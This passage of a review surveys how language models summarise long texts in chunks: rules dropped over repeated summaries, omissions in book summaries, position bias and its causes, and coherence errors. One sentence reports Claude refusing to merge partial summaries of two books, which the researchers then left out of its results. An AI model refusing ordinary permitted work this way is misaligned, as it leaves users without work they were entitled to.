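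About a third of the rules remained by the tenth round. Almost none would have remained if every round had kept the same share as the first, about 69%. The difference is partly because the average combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The GPT models also summarised their histories up to 28 times per run in some settings, so they may dominate the later averages and make the loss over time look steeper than it was for any one model.

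*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rounds, because a mistake in one summary affects the next. The number of missing rules instead rises most in the first round. But the prediction is about errors in the final task, and the number of missing rules has to level off eventually because it cannot exceed three.

Salle and colleagues found that in 44 real coding sessions, the agents' summaries lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model keeps the information needed to continue the task. A running summary of a novel could lose the uncle's left-handedness in the same way, since nothing in chunk 4 depends on it.

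### What readers of 26 books found missing

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran the first large human study of errors and omissions in book summaries, *FABLES*. Paying people to read long books to judge summaries would have cost too much, so they recruited 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure. The 26 books averaged 121,000 tokens. All but three were novels from 2023 or 2024, which made it less likely that the models had been trained on them.

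Five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging, combining two summaries at a time. This produced 130 summaries of about 600 tokens each, which GPT-4 broke into 3,158 claims. The readers checked every claim against the book, then wrote free-form comments on omissions and other faults. They were paid $200 per book and spent about 11 hours on each. Kim and colleagues went through the comments and noted which summaries readers had criticised for leaving out content.

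| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Summaries faulted for omissions | Claims per summary | Claims rated faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 52.0% | 22.9 | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 80.8% | 21.7 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 65.4% | 26.2 | 78.2% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 65.4% | 27.5 | 68.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.6% | 23.2 | 71.5% |

Claude's large chunks may not explain its result. GPT-4 Turbo, with chunks of 100,000 tokens, drew more complaints than GPT-4 with chunks of 2,048, and the three models that shared the smallest chunk size differ by 19 points. Each model ran at only one chunk size, so the effect of chunking can't be separated from the effect of the model. The samples are also so small that one book changes a percentage by about four points. The amount of content doesn't explain the ranking either, since Claude's summaries contained fewer claims than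 GPT-4's, though those claims were apparently better chosen.

It is unclear how often Claude was given a whole book at once. By the paper's token counts, 25 of the 26 books fit into one of Claude's chunks, compared with only five for GPT-4 Turbo. Yet Claude refused to merge the partial summaries of two books, and Kim and colleagues then left both books out of its results. Those books had about 50,000 and 90,000 tokens, so their summaries should not have needed merging.

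The summaries most often left out key events. Depending on the model, 33% to 65% of summaries omitted some of them, and 17% to 39% omitted significant details. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral each left out a crucial character in 23% of their summaries. Readers also found relationships and themes missing.

The paper prints all five summaries of *Divine Rivals*, a fantasy novel by Rebecca Ross in which a reporter falls for an anonymous correspondent who turns out to be her rival at the newspaper. This case resembles the forged letter because the correspondence begins long before the reveal. Claude and GPT-4 identified the correspondent. GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral mentioned the letters but not who wrote them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo left out the correspondence. GPT-4 included the connection even though it worked from almost 70 chunks, presumably because the scene in which the heroine recognises him identifies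 him as both the correspondent and the rival. GPT-4 Turbo omitted the connection although it needed only two chunks.

Mixtral's summary of the same novel ends with the author's thanks to her agents, editors and cover designer. The chunking program had kept the front and back matter. In some books, the last chunk contained little else, and its summary was merged with the others. Front and back matter distorted 19% to 35% of each model's summaries, except Claude's. Removing it before chunking would be an easy improvement.

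Readers also complained that at least 20% of Claude's summaries and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's overemphasized the book's ending at the expense of its beginning. Kim and colleagues suspect a problem with long inputs, since both models often received the entire book. But these percentages represent only about five books for Claude and two for GPT-4 Turbo.

### Comparing methods with the same model

*BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran several methods with the same model, GPT-4o mini, to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Each method summarized 30 public-domain books, writing 14 summaries per book of up to 300 tokens, each for a different genre such as romance or crime. To test the summaries, GPT-4o mini read each book in 1,200-character pieces, recorded the relations between characters, events and ideas, and wrote questions about the most important ones.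 A model then answered the questions using the summary, and the score measured how closely the wording of its answers matched that of the expected answers.

| Length of book (words) | Hierarchical merging | Incremental updating | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20,000 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.1 |
| 90,000 to 110,000 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| Over 200,000 | 20.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Hierarchical merging scored higher than incremental updating at every length, and also with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Miyazato and colleagues suggest that picking out relevant content is harder when a model has to handle the old summary and a new chunk together. But the gaps were all under one point on a 100-point scale, which is weak evidence for choosing one method over the other. Retrieving passages that match the requested genre scored clearly lower than hierarchical merging on short books and about the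 same on the others. Scores fell as books got longer, but this is little evidence about the effect of splitting, because a 300-token summary has to leave out more of a longer book.

The questions are also poorly suited to finding losses caused by splitting. GPT-4o mini scored each relation from a short piece of text and raised the score when the relation came up again, so relations that the book repeats are more likely to get questions. A clue that appears once, in half a sentence, would probably not get one. The experiment has no whole-text summaries for comparison.

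### Details also disappear without splitting

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave models entire books, 16 recent novels averaging 101,000 tokens. They used chunks only to write the test. For each chunk of 4,000 tokens, GPT-4o listed facts at three levels. The root is the chunk's central theme, a branch is a supporting idea or plot line, and a leaf is a specific detail. The models then answered 814 queries, each about one chunk. Recall is the share of the listed facts that appeared in the answer. These are the ranges across six models:

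| Level | Recall, questions of meaning | Recall, questions of plot |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.76–0.90 | 0.77–0.95 |
| Branch | 0.43–0.54 | 0.43–0.64 |
| Leaf | 0.11–0.27 | 0.15–0.38 |

Even with the full text and a question about the relevant part, the best model left out more than 60% of the leaf facts. Recall of details was also up to 0.10 lower for the middle of a book than for its beginning or end. Longer answers did not contain noticeably more of the facts, so limited length was probably not the main cause of the omissions. A good answer doesn't need every detail, so low recall at the leaf level is only partly a fault. The result also shows that a detail missing from a chunked summary was not necessarily lost because of chunking.

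The models in that study date from 2024. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 150 public-domain novels and compared their summaries with Wikipedia's plot summaries. A model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, which showed how many chapters a summary skipped.

| Writer | Average length (tokens) | Chapters skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia editors | 990 | 22% |
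| GPT 5.4 | 1,187 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 696 | 24% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,257 | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 591 | 45% |

GPT 5.4 skipped fewer chapters than the human writers, but it also wrote more. Length alone doesn't explain coverage, since Llama 4 Scout wrote the longest summaries and still skipped over a third of the chapters. These averages include prompts that gave only the title and author. With the full text, the nine models in the study skipped 27% of chapters on average, compared with 42% without it. Some chapters may not need to be in a summary.

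GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also emphasized endings. On a scale where 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end, the average sentence described a point at 0.57 for both models and 0.54 for Wikipedia, a difference of about one chapter in a typical novel of 32. The difference was larger when the models had the full text, so the emphasis that Kim and colleagues noticed in Claude 3 Opus also occurs in other models and does not require splitting.

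Splitting may even reduce omission. *AstroMLab 5* (2025), which summarised 408,590 astrophysics papers, first gave models whole papers and found that they often left out important details, especially about methods. It then switched to chunks of about 10,000 characters, processed in order with the earlier compressed chunks as context. This was an observation during development, without a controlled comparison. A plausible explanation is that every chunk produces its own output, so no section can go completely uncovered at the first stage.

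### How to measure what is missing

An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because there is nothing in the summary to check against the source. *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on hospital records, divides the problem into judging whether a piece of content belongs in the summary and whether it is there. Its method estimates what belongs by learning from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. A new novel has no past summaries to learn from, so deciding what belongs requires a person or a different method.

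Checking a summary against a list of reference facts works well for finding out whether the summary includes them. Deng and colleagues' automatic check agreed with experts 98.1% of the time. But GPT-4o compiled the list one chunk at a time and removed facts that seemed minor. It would probably have discarded the uncle's left-handedness, as a chunk summariser would, because the detail seems minor within its chunk. A test built this way can therefore miss omissions caused by splitting the document.

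Question answering has the same weakness if the questions come from small chunks. The answering model can also fill gaps from memory, especially with famous books. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, once from the full text and once from memory. The models rated the summaries based on the text as more complete for most books, but usually rated the ones from memory as more complete for *Ulysses*. A chunked system could therefore lose a scene from a classic and still produce a complete summary by filling in the scene from memory. Miyazato and colleagues and Hicke and colleagues both used public-domain books, so their results may understate omission in unfamiliar texts.

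Readers who know the whole book can notice when a summary leaves out a clue. Hiring them is expensive, at about $40 per summary in Kim and colleagues' study, and they mention only the omissions that occur to them. A yes-or-no count of their complaints also gives the omission of a subplot as much weight as the omission of the murderer's identity.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) propose an automatic test of whether a summary contains a given fact. They change the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much less probable a model then finds the same summary. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and barely change if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method correctly identified the summary with the omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%,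 and the best existing method they tried reached 64%. But when they subtracted the effect of harmless rewording, a simpler version of the test scored only 59% to 62%, so much of the signal came from wording rather than content. The method also needs someone to name the fact in advance, so it could reveal a missing detail such as the uncle's left-handedness only to a user who already knew that it mattered.

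## Do the early parts of a document dominate the result?

A summary of the example novel might give a lot of space to the heroine's childhood because it is important, or only because it comes first. Order can affect the output in three ways, and each procedure is subject to a different combination of them.

In incremental updating, the running summary can influence how the model reads later chunks. If the summary presents the book as the story of a lonely childhood, the model may look in chunk 40 for what adds to that story and omit a bank fraud that seems unrelated. But early details also have more chances to be lost, because anything from chunk 1 has to be kept through 92 rewrites, while details from chunk 93 only have to be added once. A running summary could therefore favour either the beginning or the end of the book.

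Hierarchical merging has no running summary, but the model receives the chunk summaries in some order, usually the book's, and may draw more on the first ones when it merges them.

When a model reads a whole text at once, position bias is a problem because the model's use of information depends on where that information appears in the input. The same bias explains why merging order matters when a model combines a list of summaries. It is easier to test in that case, because one can shuffle the summaries and merge them again.

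| Procedure | Running summary | Order of merging | Position within a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text reading | no | no | across the whole document |
| Hierarchical merging | no | yes | within each chunk |
| Incremental updating | yes | no | between the old summary and the new chunk |

### One set of interviews, read in three ways

*Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye, 2026) compared reading transcripts whole with two kinds of chunking for thematic analysis, the search for recurring themes in text. The study used 82 interviews about the privacy risks of adding game elements to workplace surveys, with transcripts of about 8,000 to 13,000 words. Two researchers coded all the transcripts separately, then went back to the text to settle their disagreements, which affected 8.7% of the coded instances. The reconciled themes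 served as the answer key for the models.

Five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and ChatGPT 5.2 then analysed the same transcripts under three conditions:

- Whole transcript: one call contains everything.
- Sequential chunks: each call contains one chunk and the output from earlier chunks, much as in incremental updating.
- Parallel chunks: each call contains one chunk and nothing else, as in the first step of hierarchical merging.

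The merge involved more than asking a model to combine summaries. The model had to support every theme with a quotation from the chunk. A program discarded any theme whose quotation was missing from the text, too short, or too far from the theme in meaning. It grouped the remaining themes by similarity, and a model then wrote a definition for each group, with rules for what belonged in it. Themes ranked higher in the final list if they had support in many interviews and appeared in repeated runs.

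The *omission rate* is the percentage of the experts' themes that the model misses. If the experts identify 50 themes and the model finds 40 of them, the rate is 20%, however many other themes it lists. The *Early-Chunk Dominance Index* is the number of themes extracted from early chunks divided by the number extracted from all chunks. The paper suggests treating the first 20% of chunks as early.

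| Measure | Model | Whole transcript | Sequential chunks | Parallel chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission rate | LLaMA-1B | 36.8% | 23.5% | 5.9% |
| | ChatGPT 5.2 | 22.8% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Early-Chunk Dominance Index | LLaMA-1B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| | ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Excerpts correctly included or excluded | LLaMA-1B | 70% | 84% | 94% |
| | ChatGPT 5.2 | 85% | 92% | 95% |
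| Novelty of themes (experts' rating, 1–5) | LLaMA-1B | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| | ChatGPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa) | average of six models | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The results also became more stable. Across five runs, the average overlap between a model's outputs rose from 0.58 with whole transcripts to 0.72 with sequential chunks and 0.91 with parallel ones. Experts also rated the themes as more clearly defined. LLaMA-1B's ratings rose from 3.4 to 4.1 and 4.8 out of 5 across the same three methods.

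Adeseye and colleagues evaluated the evidence-checked merge separately. For ChatGPT, it cut the share of unsupported claims from 9% to 2% and the share of excerpts filed under more than one theme from 15% to 5%. The share of themes with enough quotations from enough different interviews rose from 63% to 96%, and the average number of raw claims combined into each final theme rose from 8.6 to 15.3. For all six models, experts rated the explanations for the merges at 4.8 or 4.9 out of 5.

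According to the paper, sequential processing makes themes from the first chunks part of every later input, so the model keeps finding them and overlooks less prominent ones. Parallel processing avoids this because it doesn't carry themes from one chunk to the next.

### Is an index of 0.07 good?

If the first 20% of chunks count as early and themes occur evenly throughout, the dominance index comes to 0.20. A fall below that is not an improvement, though the paper treats every fall as one. ChatGPT's 0.22 with sequential chunks is almost exactly even, so it shows little sign of the loop the paper describes. LLaMA-1B's 0.32 is better evidence for it. With parallel chunks, all six models scored between 0.07 and 0.09. At ChatGPT's 0.07, the opening fifth supplied only about a third of its even share, so the method may leave the early parts of a document underrepresented.

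An even spread may be the wrong expectation, because interviews tend to open with introductions and easy questions, which might yield few themes about privacy. In that case, 0.07 could be about right. The experts linked their own themes to excerpts, so the share of those excerpts that came from the first fifth of each transcript would show what the index should be, but the paper doesn't report it.

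The 0.36 for whole transcripts is even harder to interpret. The paper defines the index for sequential execution, but a transcript processed in a single call has no chunks. One could trace each theme's quotations to their place in the transcript and count those in the first fifth, but the paper describes no such step. It also notes that whole-transcript calls were subject to the models' token limits. If a small model received only the first part of a transcript, all its themes would come from that part, whatever its biases.

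Another problem is that the paper describes the evidence-checked merge only for the chunked outputs. If the themes from whole transcripts skipped it, that may explain some of their lower agreement with the experts. It is a weaker explanation for the omission rate, since a filter that discards themes can only raise omission. But chunking also meant more calls per transcript, and each extra call is another chance to find a theme on the experts' list. A fairer test would run the whole transcript several times, pool the themes and put them through the same merge. The comparison between sequential and parallel chunks is cleaner because both used many calls and the same merge, and ChatGPT's omission rate still fell from 13.6% to 3.7% in that comparison.

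The size of that fall depends on when a model's theme counts as matching an expert's. An appendix reports "theme–expert overlap", which has the same formula as one minus the omission rate, but the values differ. For ChatGPT, the omission rates imply an overlap of 0.96 with parallel chunks and 0.77 with whole transcripts, while the paper gives 0.91 and 0.64. The two calculations presumably used different cut-offs for a match. Going by the overlap figures, ChatGPT missed 36% of the themes with whole transcripts, 22% with sequential chunks and 9% with parallel chunks. The order of the three conditions is the same, but the 9% missed with parallel chunks is more than twice the headline figure of 4%.

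The results are also surprisingly uniform. Parallel chunks cut omission by about 84% for every model, from LLaMA-1B to ChatGPT. The average kappa of 0.88 is higher than the 0.84 between the two researchers on which themes were present. That would be remarkable for a group that includes two models with under 2 billion parameters. It would be good for another team to repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

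### What happens inside one long call

Position bias became a well-known problem in 2023, when Nelson Liu and colleagues asked models questions whose answer was in one of many documents in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points. This U-shaped pattern became known as "lost in the middle".

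Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in summaries by five open models. They traced the two-word phrases in each summary back to the source and found that a disproportionate number came from the first 20% of the text. On most of the ten datasets, human-written summaries also drew more heavily on the opening, but the models did so to a greater extent. The comparison with human summaries is needed because some documents, such as news stories, put their main points first, so their openings deserve more room in a summary.

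To separate the effect of position from that of content, Ravaut and colleagues then put one relevant document among several irrelevant ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and moved the relevant one through the prompt. The summaries got worse when the relevant document was anywhere other than first or last. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated these summaries less informative but just as coherent, so a reader would probably not notice the problem.

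*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested a stronger model on only three documents at a time. Ma sorted 120 American news articles about abortion into 40 sets, each with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders, and Ma compared every overview with its three articles using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Articles scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when placed first than when placed second or third, with no significant difference between second and third. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in scores, a significant but modest effect. The effect was not significant on a measure of shared wording or on one of factual consistency.

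*When Bigger Isn't Better*, a 2026 study, gave open models news articles from the left, centre and right, and found that changing which came first typically moved the score by less than 0.02. This does not contradict Ma, because the score was a version of ROUGE, which measures shared wording, and Ma also found no significant effect on shared wording.

These experiments measure how much of the summary comes from each part of the source. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how faithful the summary is to each part. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each fully faithful to a different one of five documents. A program that checks the whole summary against document 3 will give it 20%, because that document supports only one sentence, even though nothing in the summary is wrong. Wan and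 colleagues therefore matched each sentence with the document that supported it best and used only that score.

Faithfulness was still U-shaped on four of the six datasets, with more errors about the middle documents than about the first and last. On a fifth, where the prompt asked the models to synthesise ten articles on the same news event, the trend was closer to a straight line. On the sixth, which had 100 documents per summary, GPT-4o and Claude did worse on the middle documents, while Gemini did better on them.

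They also rearranged the documents so that those most similar to a reference summary came first, in the middle or last. These are the faithfulness scores of GPT-4o's summaries:

| Source | Words per input | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related research papers (MultiXScience) | 805 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 2,850 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
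| News (MultiNews) | 4,926 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 5,826 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| 100 documents (SummHay) | 87,913 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Putting the important documents last scored higher than putting them first on four of the five datasets, so the results don't really support Wan and colleagues' interpretation that they show a preference for the original order or for important documents at the front. Most of the gaps are tiny, but on the longest input, putting the important documents last scored almost 22 points higher. This fits another of their experiments, in which they added documents to the input one at a time. On the scientific papers, faithfulness first fell and then rose past a certain length, apparently because the models had begun to concentrate on the end.

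### Why position matters to a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens, in proportions called attention weights. Most current models use *causal masking*, which restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it. The first token is therefore available to every token in the text, and each later token is available to fewer.

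Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out what this does before any training, when a token has no reason to prefer one predecessor to another and takes an equal share from each. Three tokens are enough to show the effect. In the first layer, token 1 takes everything from itself, token 2 takes half from token 1 and half from itself, and token 3 takes a third from each. So far there is no bias in what token 3 contains. In the second layer, token 3 again takes a third from each, but token 2 is now half made of token 1, and token 3 itself is a third made of it. Token 1's total share is

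1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18, or 61%.

Token 2 gets 28% and token 3 only 11%. More layers strengthen the effect. For a long text and H layers, Chowdhury's formula gives the influence of a token at position x, where 0 is the start and 1 the end, as

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) ÷ (H−1)!

With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has more than six times the influence of one at the halfway point.

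This explains a preference for the beginning but not for the end. The preference for the end comes from *residual connections*, which carry an unchanged copy of each token past every layer. If each layer's output in the three-token example is half copy and half mixture, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%. The last token gains the most, and the first still has a larger share than the middle one.

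Chowdhury found a U of this kind in an untrained 24-layer network, where the formula's ranking of positions matched the measured one almost perfectly. Removing the network's position encoding, which many had blamed for the problem, made hardly any difference. The trained version still had the U. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives the same two opposing drifts, in which causal masking shifts influence towards the start and stronger residual connections shift it towards the end. According to *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), some position encodings partly offset the drift towards the start in trained networks.

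As Chowdhury points out, how much one token can influence another is different from how accurately a model uses a passage. Training can overcome the bias or add to it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to begin with its first words, while those that had to recall only the last few words did best on the most recent ones. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. A newer Llama model recalled nearly everything but started from both ends of the list.

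The preference for the beginning also appeared in an older type of network that processes text from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on the tokens before and after it. The preference disappeared from the trained models when Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the models' *attention sinks*, early tokens that receive a large share of the attention whatever they contain. Ravaut and colleagues' experiment fits this account, because Flan-UL2, their only model with an encoder like T5's, did best when the relevant document came last.

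If the bias depends on both design and training, there is no reason to expect every model to lean the same way.

### Does splitting get rid of it?

Shorter inputs should reduce position bias, and for some texts they seem to. Ravaut and colleagues collected 225 documents whose important content started at least 1,200 words in. They tried hierarchical merging and incremental updating on these documents, using blocks of 1,500 words. Both methods improved summaries of scientific papers, perhaps because papers are already divided into sections, but seemed to make summaries of other texts worse.

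Wan and colleagues got a more negative result with GPT-4o, where both methods produced less faithful summaries than a single plain call on every dataset. With incremental updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary, which was faithful to the first document, or to move on to the last one, and it sometimes left out the documents in between altogether. The framing and attrition described at the start of this section would produce this combination.

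Adeseye and colleagues found that independent chunks did much better than whole reading, but they measured something different from Wan and colleagues. They mainly counted which themes were missing from a list that could grow as long as necessary, while Wan and colleagues checked whether the sentences in a short summary, often seven or eight sentences long, were true. Splitting can reduce omissions because every chunk gets its own output, but it can also make a summary less accurate because every merge rewrites statements without the source text. The evidence check in the interview study also removed claims that had no supporting quotation, and Wan and colleagues' merging had no such step. Most of Wan and colleagues' inputs were also under 8,000 words, which GPT-4o could read easily in one call, so splitting offered little benefit and could still lose connections between the parts.

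The most informative test of merging order is in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025). Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates, which contained 1,242 speeches in total. A separate model then read each summary and reconstructed what each speaker had said. Each reconstruction was scored on how close its meaning was to the original speech, and a speaker whom the summary ignored scored about zero.

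The models worked from the whole debate, from a merge of separate speech summaries, or from a merge by theme. In the thematic version, the model first summarised all the issues raised in the debate, then all the positions, arguments and proposals, and finally merged these four summaries. The table shows the expected score for the first speech, one halfway through and the last, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's regression:

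| Model | Whole debate | Speech summaries merged directly | Merged by theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.34 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
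| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

Merging the speech summaries directly barely changed the Claude models' preference for early speakers, but it made the two small models' preference for late speakers much stronger. Phi-4's 0.55 may be too high, because a fitted curve can exaggerate at its ends, but the direction is clear. No speech summary could have been influenced by the speeches before it, so the bias must have come from the merging call. Splitting a text therefore stops earlier parts from influencing the summaries of later ones, but it can leave the order bias from merging undiminished.

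Merging by theme flattened the curve for most models, probably because the final call no longer received a list in speaking order. This was not always an improvement, since Claude Haiku's score for the first speaker fell by 0.09 while its score for a speaker in the middle rose by only 0.03. The loss and gain were more balanced for Claude Sonnet. An instruction to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the bias in any model.

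Splitting a document into equal parts may not help either. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, divided product reviews into thirds, had Llama-3-8B summarise each third, and combined the results. The summaries became more similar to the source overall, but the share that counted as biased towards the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, even though each third was summarised at about the same length.

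The measure may be flawed. A summary counts as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeds its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. Some summaries will pass that mark by chance, and the paper doesn't report how many are closer to the middle third by the same margin. Several different remedies also raised the score, including an instruction not to omit any part of the text, which took it to 22.9%. This suggests the score partly reflects something other than position, such as the length of the summary.

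### Which end wins, and does it still matter?

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from the length of the input. Ma's three short articles produced a preference for the first, whereas GPT-4o did best with the end of a 100-document collection. Kim and colleagues' readers also noticed an overemphasis on endings in summaries of books, which are very long inputs. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude and Phi-4 leaned in opposite directions on the same debates. The type of text and the number of parts also matter. With only three articles, the middle is a single article, so a U-shaped pattern is hard to distinguish from a preference for the first.

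Newer models do much better on the original question-answering test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the document with the answer at five positions among 20. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. Most models still did slightly worse when the answer was in the middle than when it was near the start or end. Performance varied less with position in versions of DeepSeek that reason at length before answering, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to better comparison of conflicting documents. Position bias was often larger in other languages, with a gap of 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

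Better models may not account for the whole improvement since GPT-3.5, because even Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a gap of only 6.8 points in English. The other 19 documents were chosen at random from the same dataset, so most were probably irrelevant to the question, which made the right one easy to spot. Finding one relevant document is also much easier than weighing 93 chunks of a novel against each other. The bias has not gone away on that kind of task. In Hicke and colleagues' study of novels, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave endings slightly more room than human writers did.

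Interviews allow a more direct test than any of these. The order of 82 transcripts is arbitrary, so a researcher can shuffle them, repeat the analysis and see whether the themes change. Researchers can also shuffle partial summaries before merging them, as long as each is labelled with its place in the document. Adeseye and colleagues define such a measure in their appendix, the average difference between the themes from one random order of chunks and those from the other orders, but report no results for it.

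## Do summaries built from chunks read as a coherent whole?

A chunked summary of the example novel can be hard to follow even if it includes the forged letter and covers the beginning, middle and end in fair proportion, because novelists introduce a character once and then rely on the reader's memory. Marta is introduced as the notary's daughter in chunk 2 and is simply "Marta" from then on. A summary of chunk 40 alone can include the fact that Marta burned a ledger, but not who she is. If the summary of chunk 2 left her out, the final summary will mention her without explaining who she is, unless the merging call also receives passages from the book, as in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025).

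A summary loses causes in the same way when Marta burns the ledger in one chunk and her reason is in another, chunk 12. Events can also appear in the wrong order. If chunk 30 starts in the middle of a flashback, its summary may place a quarrel from twenty years ago after last week's funeral. If a scene crosses a chunk boundary, two chunk summaries will mention it, and the merged version may present it as two events.

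Chang and colleagues found that incremental updating produced more confusing summaries than hierarchical merging. They had tried it partly because each call has the story so far, which should prevent much of the incoherence.

### What readers found confusing

Their study was the first to systematically examine the coherence of book summaries written by language models. All 100 books had been published within the previous year, and no summaries of them were available online, so GPT-4 was very unlikely to have memorised any. They included novels, memoirs and other non-fiction, some with several narrators or a non-linear timeline. GPT-4 summarised every book with both procedures, using chunks of 4,096 tokens and a limit of 1,200 tokens per summary.

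Four experienced proofreaders then read the summaries without seeing the books. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote a question about it, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" Annotating each summary took about half an hour and cost $15, or $3,000 for all 200.

The readers marked 840 errors in the incremental summaries and 353 in the hierarchical ones. Chang and colleagues sorted these into eight types. In the examples below, Proctor, Thea, Caeli and Callista are characters in one of the novels.

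| Type | Example from a summary | Per 100 sentences, incremental | Per 100 sentences, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A "mysterious man" introduces Proctor to "Arrivalism", but who is he? | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event omission | Watchmen capture Proctor on a mission to find Caeli, but what happened to Caeli? | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Causal omission | Proctor questions Callista about an investigation, but why would she know anything? | 2.8 | 1.2 |
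| Discontinuity | The story suddenly switches to Thea's life in a new settlement | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Salience | A father's flight leads to a chase on a pier, which has no evident significance | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Language | Deborah is heartbroken "despite" her love for a man, when she is heartbroken because of it | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistency | Proctor marries his brother to Cynthia, who is apparently their mother | 1.0 | 1.0 |
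| Duplication | Proctor seeks money for a school roof, and later does so again | 2.1 | 1.2 |

"Omission" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this reference. It covers people, events and reasons that a summary mentions without explaining properly. A summary that never mentions Caeli is not marked for that omission. These three types of omission made up about two-thirds of the errors in incremental summaries and over half of those in hierarchical ones.

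The totals of 840 errors for incremental updating and 353 for hierarchical merging overstate the gap, because the incremental summaries were longer. Adding the rates across categories gives about 22 errors per 100 sentences for incremental updating and 13 for hierarchical merging. Together with the totals, these rates imply roughly 38 sentences per incremental summary and 28 per hierarchical one. Incremental summaries had about 1.7 times as many errors per sentence, compared with 2.4 times as many in total. The difference is still substantial, and it appears in every category except language and inconsistency, where the rates are nearly equal.

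The proofreaders later checked passages that others had highlighted, working on books they hadn't annotated themselves, and agreed that 79.7% were confusing. Nobody measured how many confusing passages the first proofreader had missed.

### From marked errors to a score

Chang and colleagues then automated the job. GPT-4 receives a summary, one sentence from it, definitions of the eight types, and two annotated summaries as examples. It either reports no confusion or names an error and asks a question about it. After it has gone through every sentence, the score is

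BooookScore = sentences without an error ÷ all sentences

Suppose a summary of the example novel has 20 sentences. GPT-4 flags sentence 6 for not explaining who Marta is, sentence 11 for not explaining who the banker is or why he fled, and sentence 17 for repeating sentence 9. These are four problems in three sentences. The score counts the sentences without problems, so it is 17 ÷ 20, or 85%.

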